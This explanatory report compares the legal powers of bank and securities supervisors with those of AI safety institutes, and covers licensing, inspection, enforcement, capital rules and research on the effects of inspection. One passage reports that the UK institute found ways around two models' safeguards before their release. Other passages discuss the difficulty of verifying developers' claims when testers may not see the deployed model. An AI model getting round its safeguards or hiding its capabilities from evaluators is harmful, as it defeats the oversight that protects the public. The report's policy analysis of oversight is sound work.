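# The legal powers that AI safety institutes lack and financial supervisors have

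## What are financial supervisors and AI safety institutes, and what is a statutory power?

Financial supervisors are public authorities that oversee individual banks, brokers, fund managers and markets under legislation. AI safety institutes are government technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Both employ specialists to examine things that private firms have built and outsiders cannot easily judge. A bank that turns an examiner away breaks the law and may lose its licence, whereas in most countries that have an AI safety institute, a developer can legally decline to share a model with it.

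### Why governments supervise banks and securities firms

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lends the money out for much longer. *Why regulate banks?* (Borchgrevink, Søvik and Vale, 2013), a memo for Norway's central bank, starts from this mismatch. A bank might owe its depositors 100 and hold loans worth 110 if it waits for the borrowers to repay, but only 80 if it has to sell them this week. It can pay everyone if depositors stay calm. But if they expect a rush to withdraw, each does better by withdrawing early, because the money will run out before everyone is paid, and the rush ruins an otherwise sound bank. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled this in 1983 and found that expecting calm and expecting a rush are both self-fulfilling.

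Deposit insurance makes customers less likely to rush to withdraw their money, but it also gives them little reason to care what the bank does with it. Even without insurance, depositors are poor monitors because they are too numerous and hold too little each to organise, and most lack the skill and information. The economist Jean Tirole, in *Financial Regulation*, therefore describes the state as the depositors' representative. This explains why governments supervise even tiny banks whose collapse would threaten nobody else.

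The collapse of a larger bank threatens others. Banks lend to one another, so when one defaults, its lenders lose money. A bank in trouble also sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets that its competitors hold. Borchgrevink and colleagues note that these forced sales spread more distress in the 2008–2009 crisis than direct losses did.

The reasons for supervising brokers, funds and exchanges overlap. *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation* (2017), the standard of IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, sets three aims for regulation: to protect investors, to keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and to reduce systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one place will bring down the wider financial system.

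Regulation in the narrow sense sets the rules, as the Federal Reserve explains in *About Bank Supervision*, while supervision examines how well a particular bank manages its risks, since no set of rules can anticipate every way to fail. Examiners do not run the bank, but they require it to correct the problems they find. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the international standard for this work, states in its introduction that supervision cannot, and should not, guarantee that banks will not fail.

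### Why governments founded AI safety institutes

The case for the institutes began with a similar gap in knowledge. On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were the ones developing it. He said they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

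Legislators gave financial supervisors legal powers because depositors could not judge for themselves whether a bank was sound. Sunak, by contrast, said Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The government would first build its own capacity to test models.

The first institutes followed within days. The US government announced its own on 1 November 2023 (ANSI, *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium*, 2023). The US Department of Commerce placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The institute's tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where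 researchers could test models.

On 2 November 2023, as an international AI summit closed at Bletchley Park, Britain launched what is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team with £100 million of initial funding. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its job was to test new models before and after release. Japan opened a third institute on 14 February 2024, inside a public agency for information technology. According to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), an announcement by Japan's economy ministry, METI, its tasks are to study evaluation standards and methods and to cooperate with its British and American counterparts. An international network of such institutes has existed since 2024, and the UK and US governments renamed theirs in 2025.

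Britain, the United States and Japan founded the first AI safety institutes, and none of them set out to create a regulator. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute was "not a regulator", would hold no responsibility for release decisions and did not aim to designate any system as safe. Its research would depend on access to the most advanced models, and the government relied on pledges from the leading companies to provide it. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* lists "no regulatory powers" among the traits that the three institutes shared.

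The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can request information from developers and impose sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI website. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

### What makes a power statutory

A statutory power is the authority that legislation gives a public body to require or forbid something, with a legal consequence for refusal. Several weaker arrangements can produce the same behaviour while relations are good, but they fail when a firm refuses to cooperate.

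A *statutory basis* means only that a law establishes a body or assigns it a task. A parliament could pass an act that creates an institute, funds it for ten years and directs it to study dangerous models, without requiring developers to give it documents or do anything else. The act would make the institute harder for a later minister to abolish.

A *contract* binds the parties that sign it. If one of them breaks its terms, the other can go to court, but a firm is free not to sign or to let the agreement lapse. Contracts can still give a private body considerable power over its members. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Losing membership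 was no threat to a bank that had never joined. Bank supervision later moved to a statutory basis.

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a firm can break without legal consequence. The testing agreement that developers and governments reached at Bletchley Park was voluntary, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub Rishi Sunak says*. Sunak said there that binding requirements would probably have to come later.

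*Political pressure* works through the prospect of consequences such as public criticism, a lost government contract or a new bill. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), a summary of research on the first institutes, observes that their governmental status gives them leverage over companies unwilling to cooperate. But that leverage depends on the politics of the moment, and no court will enforce it.

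A June 2026 case involved both voluntary access and statutory power. AISI had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, using access that Anthropic gave voluntarily. One member said in a House of Lords debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released the technology anyway. The US government then used export controls, a power that no safety institute holds, to have the models cut off. Another member said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

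The first speaker asked ministers to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister replied by describing AISI's tests, the government's advice to companies, and the role of existing regulators in each sector. Feryal Clark (2025) had given much the same answer a year earlier in *AI Security Institute*, replying to a written question about statutory powers for the institute. That answer announced no such powers and pointed to existing regulators.

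### Six powers

Financial supervisors' legal powers vary by country, but most of those relevant to a comparison with AI safety institutes fall into six categories. The table illustrates each with an example of a local council overseeing a restaurant, and shows where each power appears in the two international standards for financial supervision.

| Power | What the authority may do | An everyday case | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | IOSCO |
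|---|---|---|---|---|
| To license | Decide who may enter the business, and on what conditions | A restaurant cannot open until the council approves it. | Principle 5 | Principle 29 |
| To demand information | Require documents, data and answers | The owner must send the council the fridge-temperature log. | Principle 10 | Principle 10 |
| To enter and examine | Inspect premises, records and systems, and question staff | An inspector walks into the kitchen and opens the fridge. | Principle 1 | Principle 10 |
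| To give orders | Require a change, or require the firm to stop | The inspector tells the owner to close the kitchen tonight. | Principle 11 | Principle 11 |
| To punish | Impose fines or other penalties | An owner who reopens in defiance of the order pays a fine. | Principle 11 | Principle 11 |
| To share findings abroad | Pass confidential information to foreign authorities | The inspector warns colleagues across the border about a supplier's bad meat. | Principle 3 | Principles 13–15 |

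These standards are not law. The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, can describe the powers a supervisor ought to have, but only a national legislature (or the EU's) can grant them. The grid records what the law allows, which can differ from what an authority does. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which held broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

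Licensing puts the burden of proof on the firm, which must show that it meets the criteria before it may act. The authority can later take the permission away. Without licensing, a firm may act until the authority finds grounds to intervene. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a licensing approach for AI in which legislation would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

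Wills reduces supervision to strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. In the grid, the powers to demand information and to examine provide the first, and orders and penalties provide much of the second. A supervisor can do little with its discretion if it lacks information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for an AI supervisory authority, treats adequate information as necessary for all enforcement, so it includes powers to request documents and investigate on site.

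Sharing information requires nothing further of the firm, but the grid includes it as a power because the information a firm must hand over is usually confidential, and an official who passes it on without legal authority may break the law. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's standard, a supervisor may give such information to a foreign counterpart after taking reasonable steps to ensure the recipient will keep it confidential and use it only for supervision.

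### Testing a model, verifying a claim and enforcing a rule

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

An institute can *test* the model. Its specialists ask for the kind of help a weapon-maker would need and study the answers. If the model supplies a dangerous missing step, the announcement is false, but if it supplies nothing useful, the specialists have learned only that their questions drew nothing out in the time they had. The UK government acknowledged this limit in its plans for the institute. It stated that the evaluations are not a pass/fail test, and one of the research problems it set was that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do.

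To *verify* the claim is to use evidence that the developer does not control to establish whether it is true. The specialists would need to know things they cannot learn from the model's answers, such as whether they received the version that customers will get, whether the developer's own staff ran harder tests and what they found, and whether a copy without safeguards is in use inside the company. The evidence is in records, on servers and with employees. The British government acknowledged in 2023 that no outside party, itself included, could verify the results of the tests that AI companies ran on their own models. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty with a bank's account of its own finances. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects them to collect regular reports from banks and then check those reports independently, through on-site examinations or outside experts.

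An authority can *enforce* a rule only if one exists, for example a law against releasing a model that gives such help. If a developer breaks the rule, the authority orders it to withdraw the model or fines it. The authority may do this without testing anything itself, if somebody else supplies the proof. Conversely, an institute may test a model expertly in a country where no rule forbids its release.

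An institute can test a model with the developer's permission, and hardly needs permission if the model is already on public sale. Enforcement against an unwilling firm requires legal power by definition. It is less clear how much legal power verification needs. A developer might volunteer its records and let inspectors in, and an institute could then check a good deal without any statute. But a firm that chooses what to hand over still controls the evidence, which suggests that verification needs at least the powers to demand information and to examine the firm. It may also need the power to punish, because a duty to answer has little effect if a firm can lie without penalty. The Basel standard has supervisors impose sanctions for misreporting.

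*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that regulators of the most capable models have reporting requirements and investigative powers, and that independent third parties verify developers' key claims. This division of work does not settle which of the six powers the verifier itself needs, which matters to a government that plans to rely on the findings of an institute at home or abroad.

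## What can a bank or securities supervisor make a firm do?

In Britain, most of a financial supervisor's powers are in one statute, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Two regulators use it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, monitors the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) monitors how those firms treat customers and behave in markets, and is the sole supervisor of most other financial firms.

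In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees brokers, investment advisers and exchanges.

The 2024 revision of the Basel Committee's international standard, the Core Principles, has 29 principles. The first 13 concern supervisors themselves, and the other 16 set out what supervisors should require of banks. Under these principles, a supervisor should have full access to a bank's board, managers, staff and records, and should be able to act before an unsafe practice causes damage.

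### Permission to do business

Section 19 of the British Act forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom, or to claim to, without authorisation or an exemption. Accepting deposits and managing other people's investments are regulated activities. According to the Act's explanatory notes, breaking this ban is a crime, and agreements made in breach of it may be unenforceable. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

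Firms apply for permission under Part 4A of the Act. A bank applies to the PRA, which needs the FCA's consent to grant it. The regulator must ensure that the applicant will meet, and continue to meet, the "threshold conditions", which include adequate resources, suitable management and a structure that a supervisor can effectively oversee. The regulator can also grant less than the applicant wanted, by describing the permitted activity more narrowly or attaching limitations. For instance, the PRA can let a new bank open with a low cap on its deposits until its systems are ready.

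The law treats a firm that has permission for one activity but carries on another differently from a firm with no authorisation. Under section 20, it has broken a regulatory requirement. This is usually not a crime, but some customers who lose money as a result can sue.

In the United States, a national bank needs a charter from the OCC and a state bank needs one from its state. Nearly all banks also need deposit insurance, so the FDIC helps decide who may enter the business. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, most brokers must register with the SEC before they trade for customers. The SEC has 45 days to grant an application or begin proceedings to deny it. Most brokers must also join FINRA, an industry body that vets applicants under the SEC's oversight.

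### Information and inspection

Section 165 of the Act lets either British regulator require a firm to hand over information or documents within a reasonable period. An officer with written authorisation can require them without delay. The regulator can also require the firm to verify what it provides. The power extends to other companies in the same group and to firms that used to be authorised.

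The main limit is that the regulator must reasonably need the material for its statutory work, though it does not have to suspect wrongdoing. Mills & Reeve, a law firm that advises companies on such notices, says the power applies even when no formal investigation has begun. It also says that firms regularly provide information the FCA could not strictly compel, because withholding it might breach their other regulatory duties.

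A regulator that needs an expert opinion as well as documents can use section 166 of the Act to commission a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator can appoint this expert itself, or make the supervised firm appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved. The supervised firm and anyone who has provided it with services on the matter must give the expert all reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so. Even when the regulator appoints the expert, its rules can make the supervised firm pay.

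If a regulator has good reason to look into a firm's business, or suspects particular offences, it can appoint investigators under section 167 or 168 of the Act. They can summon people to interviews and require answers. Section 175 lets them demand a document from a third party who holds it, and require the firm's directors, auditors or employees to explain it. If someone fails to produce a document, the investigators can require them to say where it is. Banks have some protection for confidential information about customers who are not under investigation, but the investigating authority can specifically authorise a demand for it.

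Under section 177, a person who knowingly or recklessly gives false information in answer to one of these demands faces up to two years in prison. A court can treat an unexcused refusal to answer as contempt.

The FCA's rules require firms to admit its staff to their business premises during reasonable hours, with or without notice, but the FCA needs a warrant to enter by force. A justice of the peace can issue one under Part XI of the Act, *Information Gathering and Investigations*, if the FCA shows reasonable grounds to believe that a firm has failed to comply with a demand for documents, or would ignore such a demand or destroy the documents. The warrant authorises a police constable to enter, search, seize documents and use reasonable force. The FCA's *Search and seizure powers* (2025) explains that FCA investigators may take part only when accompanied and supervised by a constable.

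American banking law requires the responsible federal agency to conduct a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months (section 1820(d) in Justia's *2021 US Code*, 2021). The interval is 18 months for a bank that has less than $3 billion in assets, is well capitalised and meets other conditions, including good management at its last examination, according to the copy of the code on CustomsMobile. Examiners can take testimony under oath. They review the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements, and give it a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

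The SEC has no set timetable for examining brokers. Under the 1934 Act, it can conduct reasonable examinations of a broker's records at any time and decide which brokers to visit. To compel testimony or documents in an investigation, its staff need a formal order that authorises subpoenas. Since March 2025, only the commissioners have been able to grant that order. They had previously delegated the decision to the head of enforcement. If someone ignores a subpoena, the SEC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

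### The 36-hour rule

Supervisors also require firms to report some events without being asked. Under a rule that the three US banking agencies adopted in November 2021, a bank must notify its federal supervisor of a serious computer-security incident as soon as possible and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. Banks have had to comply since May 2022.

The rule covers incidents that have actually harmed an information system or the data in it, so an attempted break-in that the bank blocks does not count. The incident must also have materially disrupted, or be reasonably likely to materially disrupt, services to a material portion of customers, a business line whose failure would cause the bank a material loss, or operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

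Suppose ransomware locks a bank's payment system on a Friday night. Technicians investigate, and at noon on Saturday the managers conclude that most customers will be unable to make payments. The 36 hours start then, so the bank has until midnight on Sunday to notify its supervisor. An email or telephone call is enough, since the notice is meant as an early warning and the agencies did not ask for a full analysis at that stage.

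### Orders to change or stop

British regulators can use their control over permissions to change how a firm operates. Section 55J of the Act lets them vary or cancel a firm's permission, and section 55L lets the FCA impose requirements, such as a ban on taking new customers. Section 55M gives the PRA a similar power. According to its handbook, the FCA can act when a firm appears likely to stop satisfying a threshold condition, or when a change is desirable to meet the FCA's statutory objectives. It does not have to prove that the firm has broken a rule. In urgent cases the change can take effect immediately.

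In the United States, most demands for change begin less formally, with examiners listing problems in a report as "matters requiring attention" and expecting the bank's board to fix them. If the board does not, or if the problem is serious, the agency can act under section 1818 of Title 12, the part of the US Code on banking. After serving a notice of charges and holding a hearing, it can order the bank to cease and desist from an "unsafe or unsound practice" or a violation of law. The order can also require corrective steps, such as returning money to customers or disposing of risky loans. If waiting for the hearing would be dangerous, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect on delivery.

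The same section lets the agency remove a director or manager and ban that person from banking. The agency must establish misconduct, a harmful effect or personal gain, and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The SEC can issue cease-and-desist orders too, and after a hearing it can suspend or revoke a broker's registration.

### What happens when a bank's capital runs low

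In most of these cases the supervisor decides whether to use its power. A US law called prompt corrective action reduces that discretion when a bank is short of capital. A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with little capital can become insolvent after a few bad loans.

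Congress passed the law in December 1991, after a decade in which supervisors let many failing savings institutions stay open and lose more money. It appears as section 1831o in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the official text. The law sorts banks into five categories and sets consequences for each. It leaves most of the thresholds to the agencies, whose regulations use several ratios, two of which are in the table. The leverage ratio compares a bank's core capital with its assets, and the total risk-based ratio uses a broader measure of capital and gives riskier assets more weight.

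| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | As above, plus limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, no dividends, limits on growth |
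| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Not used | A receiver, or a documented alternative, within 90 days |

A bank falls into a lower category if it misses any one of the minimum ratios. The example below uses only the leverage ratio and ignores tax and money already set aside for losses.

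Suppose a bank reports assets of $1,000 million and capital of $55 million. Its ratio is 5.5%, so it is well capitalised. Examiners then arrive and read the files on its loans to property developers. Several borrowers have stopped paying, and the buildings that secure their loans are worth less than the bank's records show. The examiners conclude that the bank will never recover $22 million and classify that amount as a loss. Once the bank writes it off, assets fall to $978 million and capital to $33 million:

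33 ÷ 978 = 3.4%

Suppose examiners find that a bank's borrowers had stopped paying before the examination, and that the bank's own report had overstated its capital ratio. The law's restrictions depend on that ratio, so the bank is treated as undercapitalised only once the ratio is corrected. Under 12 U.S.C. 1831n, available on govinfo, the accounting rules for these reports are meant to reflect capital accurately and make prompt corrective action easier. Examiners check whether a particular bank has followed those rules.

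An undercapitalized bank may not pay dividends. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and its supervisor generally has 60 days to act on it. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not let its average total assets grow from one quarter to the next. It also needs approval to open a branch or enter a new line of business.

The bank needs about $6.4 million of new capital to return to 4%. If a parent company controls the bank, the agency cannot accept the plan unless the parent guarantees that the bank will comply. The law limits the parent's liability to the lesser of 5% of the bank's assets, about $49 million here, and the amount needed to meet the capital standards.

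If the bank submits no acceptable plan, or fails in any material respect to carry one out, the agency must treat it as if it were significantly undercapitalised and impose at least one stronger measure. The agency can order the bank to sell shares, shrink, or end an activity that poses excessive risk. It can also order the bank to dismiss directors and senior executives who held office for more than 180 days before the capital shortage began. Senior executives cannot receive a bonus without the agency's written approval.

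Now suppose another $15 million of loans fail. Capital falls to $18 million and assets to $963 million, a ratio of 1.9%. The bank is now critically undercapitalised, although it still has more assets than debts. If this happens on 1 March, the agency has until 30 May to appoint a receiver, which takes over the bank and sells or closes it, or a conservator, which runs it. The agency can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the agency documents why that would be better. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the agency makes it again.

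If a bank remains critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the agency supervising it must generally appoint a receiver. The exception requires the heads of the agency and the FDIC to certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. The bank must also have positive net worth, follow its capital plan, show sustainable earnings and be reducing its share of bad loans.

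The supervisor must also account for its own work. If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general must ordinarily report on why the loss occurred and how the supervisor oversaw the bank. These reports are a major source of evidence on how well examination works.

A weakness of prompt corrective action is that its deadlines depend on a ratio that can look healthy while a bank is in trouble. The law partly allows for this. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, an agency that finds a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition can apply some restrictions earlier, such as making an adequately capitalised bank follow rules meant for undercapitalised ones. This step is optional, unlike the 90-day deadline.

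### Fines

British law sets no maximum fine for a financial firm. If a regulator considers that a firm has broken a relevant requirement, section 206 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets it impose a penalty "of such amount as it considers appropriate". The regulators can also censure firms publicly and suspend their permissions.

For US banks, section 1818 sets maximum daily penalties that rise with the seriousness of the violation. Before adjustment for inflation, they are $5,000 for an ordinary violation and $25,000 for more serious misconduct, such as reckless unsafe practices or violations that form a pattern. For the worst knowing violations, the maximum is $1 million or 1% of the bank's total assets, whichever is less. Because the penalties accumulate daily, a bank can owe far more if it delays correcting a violation.

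### Help for foreign supervisors

Section 169 of the British Act lets the FCA or PRA demand documents from a British firm or appoint an investigator on behalf of an overseas regulator, even if the suspected offence took place abroad. Before agreeing, the British regulator may consider whether the foreign country would do the same for Britain, how serious the case is, and whether the law at issue has a close British parallel. It can ask the foreign regulator to contribute to the cost.

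A representative of the foreign regulator may attend and take part in interviews, provided the information will receive safeguards equivalent to Britain's. In Britain, sections 348 and 352 make it a crime for an official to disclose confidential information about a firm without consent or another legal basis. The SEC can similarly investigate for a foreign securities authority, even if the conduct would not have broken US law. The effect of such arrangements depends on each supervisor's legal powers at home.

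### Appeals and jury trials

A British firm can challenge a regulator's decision to fine it, or to vary its permission, in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. In a dispute over a fine, the tribunal decides for itself what penalty, if any, is appropriate. It can only uphold most supervisory decisions or send them back for the regulator to reconsider. A regulator can compel a person to answer questions, but prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against that person in a criminal trial. Firms do not have to disclose legally privileged advice.

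One British procedure gives firms less immediate protection. After two written notices, the FCA can cancel the permission of a firm that appears to have stopped doing any regulated business. The FCA says the firm cannot challenge the cancellation directly in the tribunal, but it has 12 months to apply for an annulment and can challenge the result there.

In the United States, a bank can ask a federal appeals court to review a cease-and-desist order issued after a hearing. It can also appeal within the agency against an examiner's classification of a significant loan, so the bank in the example could have contested the $22 million write-off. But Congress excluded decisions to take prompt corrective action from that internal appeal. If the agency dismisses a manager under the capital rules, the manager has ten days to petition for reinstatement and must prove that staying would materially strengthen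 the bank's ability to recover.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court further limited the SEC's powers by holding, six votes to three, that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The majority reasoned that the charge closely resembled fraud claims that ordinary courts had always heard, and that a fine meant to punish was for those courts to impose.

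The SEC can still seek such fines, but only in federal court. The ruling did not address the SEC's powers to register, examine and subpoena firms, or the banking agencies' power to impose fines. How far its reasoning applies to the banking agencies' fines is disputed, and depends largely on whether a charge such as "unsafe or unsound practice" has a counterpart in the older common law.

### Narrower supervision of US banks since 2025

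In 2025 the US banking agencies began to narrow what examiners look for. In March the OCC stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would harm them, and the Federal Reserve did the same in June. Critics believed examiners had used the practice to press banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers.

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a regulation to define "unsafe or unsound practice", which the statute leaves undefined. Under the proposal, a practice would qualify only if it was imprudent and either had already materially harmed the bank's finances or was likely to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies also proposed to issue matters requiring attention only for violations of banking law and for practices that could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm. In November the Federal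 Reserve published instructions telling its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

On 1 January 2026, the OCC separately dropped its own policy-based examination requirements for community banks and let examiners fit their work to each bank's size and risks. The statutory timetable for on-site examinations still applied.

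Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the new approach as a way to stop paperwork from distracting examiners from serious dangers. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously held her post, warned that it would make it harder for examiners to act before problems grew. They disagree about how early a weakness in management predicts a financial loss. In the example above, the bank's staff might have gone years without checking what the developers' buildings were worth. The capital ratio would not have fallen until the loans failed, so an examiner who objected earlier would have had to base the objection on the bank's procedures.

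These agency decisions did not repeal the powers in sections 1818, 1820 or 1831o, which only Congress can repeal. Future Federal Reserve leaders could withdraw the instructions to examiners on their own authority, but a final regulation would bind the agencies until they completed a new rulemaking.

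## How much do inspection powers reveal about banks?

A supervisor that can read a bank's loan files may or may not find losses that the bank has not reported. Economists have used confidential central bank records to measure what examiners find and what banks do afterwards.

Supervisors send more examiners to banks that already worry them, so inspected banks would look worse than others in a simple comparison even if the inspections achieved nothing. The researchers therefore looked for banks that received more scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their health.

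### What inspectors find in the loan files

A bank can delay writing down a bad loan by lending the borrower more money to keep up the payments, which protects the bank's capital ratio. Economists call a borrower that survives this way a zombie firm.

Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, studied two special inspections of Portugal's eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. The 2012 inspection covered construction and real estate, and the 2013 inspection covered company loans in all sectors. Inspectors went through individual credit files and could question borrowers directly.

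In 2012 inspectors examined loans worth €39 billion and concluded that the banks needed to set aside another €861 million for losses, about 2.2% of the amount examined. In 2013 they examined €53 billion and found a shortfall of €1.1 billion, about 2.1%. Shortfalls of this size matter because banks have little capital relative to their loans. If a bank's capital equals 8% of its loans, an unrecorded loss of 2% of loans would wipe out a quarter of that capital.

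The researchers then asked whether the inspections changed lending. They counted a firm as a zombie if its debts exceeded its assets. For example, if a bank increased its lending to 18 of every 100 zombies and 20 of every 100 healthy borrowers in a typical quarter before an inspection, and to 15 and 21 afterwards, the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 6. If the gap at uninspected banks did not change, the researchers would attribute the 4 extra points to the inspection. They also compared different banks' lending to the same firm, so a change in the firm's own circumstances could not explain the result.

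The 2013 inspection reduced the chance that a bank would lend more to a zombie firm in a given quarter by 3.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the usual 18%. The 2012 inspection on construction and real estate reduced it by 4.4 points. Inspectors had not told the banks to cut off any particular firm.

Banks began to cut back as soon as the 2013 inspection started, before the inspectors reported. Bonfim and colleagues infer that the banks already knew they were overstating the quality of their loans. If so, the inspectors uncovered information the banks had been keeping from their supervisor.

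The effect may not have spread beyond the loans that inspectors examined. After the 2012 inspection, the researchers found no significant change in the same banks' lending to zombie firms in accommodation and food services, a sector they treated as uninspected. But the margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points either way, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

The two inspections also took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours. The researchers estimate that this cost up to about €10 million.

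*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) examined more routine work, the Bank of Italy's surprise inspections of small mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. Each year, about 143 banks were eligible after screening. A computer ranked them, but the central bank had enough staff to inspect only about 77, so the other 66 served as a comparison group. A typical inspection took five people and 66 days. Inspectors could read internal documents and the bank's emails with borrowers, which banks do not include in their regular reports.

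Within the first quarter after an inspection, banks increased the amount of loans they classified as bad by about 3.6%, and the money they set aside for losses by 3.8%. Total lending fell by 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover, but the entire cut was in lending to weak firms. Board members became more likely to leave, and banks hired more staff to monitor risks internally.

These results depend on the central bank having chosen among eligible banks in a way that was close to random. The ranking formula is secret, the researchers could not see how the uninspected banks ranked, and the central bank added about seven banks a year on other grounds, such as tip-offs. But the inspected and uninspected banks looked similar before the inspections and had followed the same trends, which makes the comparison credible. Eligible banks were weaker than those the screening had excluded, so inspectors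 might find less at a healthier bank.

### Announced reviews and remote checks

Surprise matters in inspections because a bank with notice can prepare. *Stressed Banks* examines a review of bank assets that the European Central Bank announced in advance. After the announcement, the banks under review cut their lending and their holdings of riskier securities. After the review, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier lending.

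Supervisors can also check banks remotely. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) studies actions that Brazil's central bank took on the basis of its monitoring software. Banks responded by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risks they had reported, and by lending less to weak firms. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2017) studies an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's remote monitoring. The affected banks did more to make their reported earnings look better, and their market value fell by 7% relative to their book value, which suggests that shareholders had benefited from the monitoring.

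Remote checks rely heavily on what the bank reports. Santoni (2026) argues in *The Limits of Supervising at a Distance* that on-site work remains essential, and notes that reviews by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank repeatedly find it among the weakest parts of supervision. Santoni runs on-site inspections at the European Central Bank, so has a professional interest in the argument.

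### Whether more attention makes banks safer

The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts, with boundaries that date from its founding. A bank that is among the largest in the St Louis district might not be among the largest in New York's. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) made use of these differences between districts. Using staff time records from 2006 to 2014, it found that roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict.

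The researchers matched each of these banks with two similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared their performance from 1991 to 2014. The closely supervised banks had a share of bad loans that was 0.48 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower, although the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak. Their earnings were 40% less variable, and the evidence for this was stronger. The gaps were widest in downturns. The closely supervised banks were also no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

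Inspections in Italy led banks to report more bad loans, whereas American banks that received more attention from supervisors reported fewer. These findings can both be true because an inspection exposes bad loans that a bank has already made, while years of close attention may discourage it from making more. The closely supervised American banks also set aside about as much for losses as similar banks that received less attention, which makes it less likely that they were hiding bad loans.

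Hirtle and colleagues could count supervisors' hours but not judge the quality of the work, and they could not tell which activities produced the effects they found. They also had no suitable matches for the largest banks, so their results apply to banks with less than about $100 billion in assets.

### When state and federal examiners take turns

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. The timetable does not depend on a bank's health, so neither group should systematically examine banks when they are in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two groups gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

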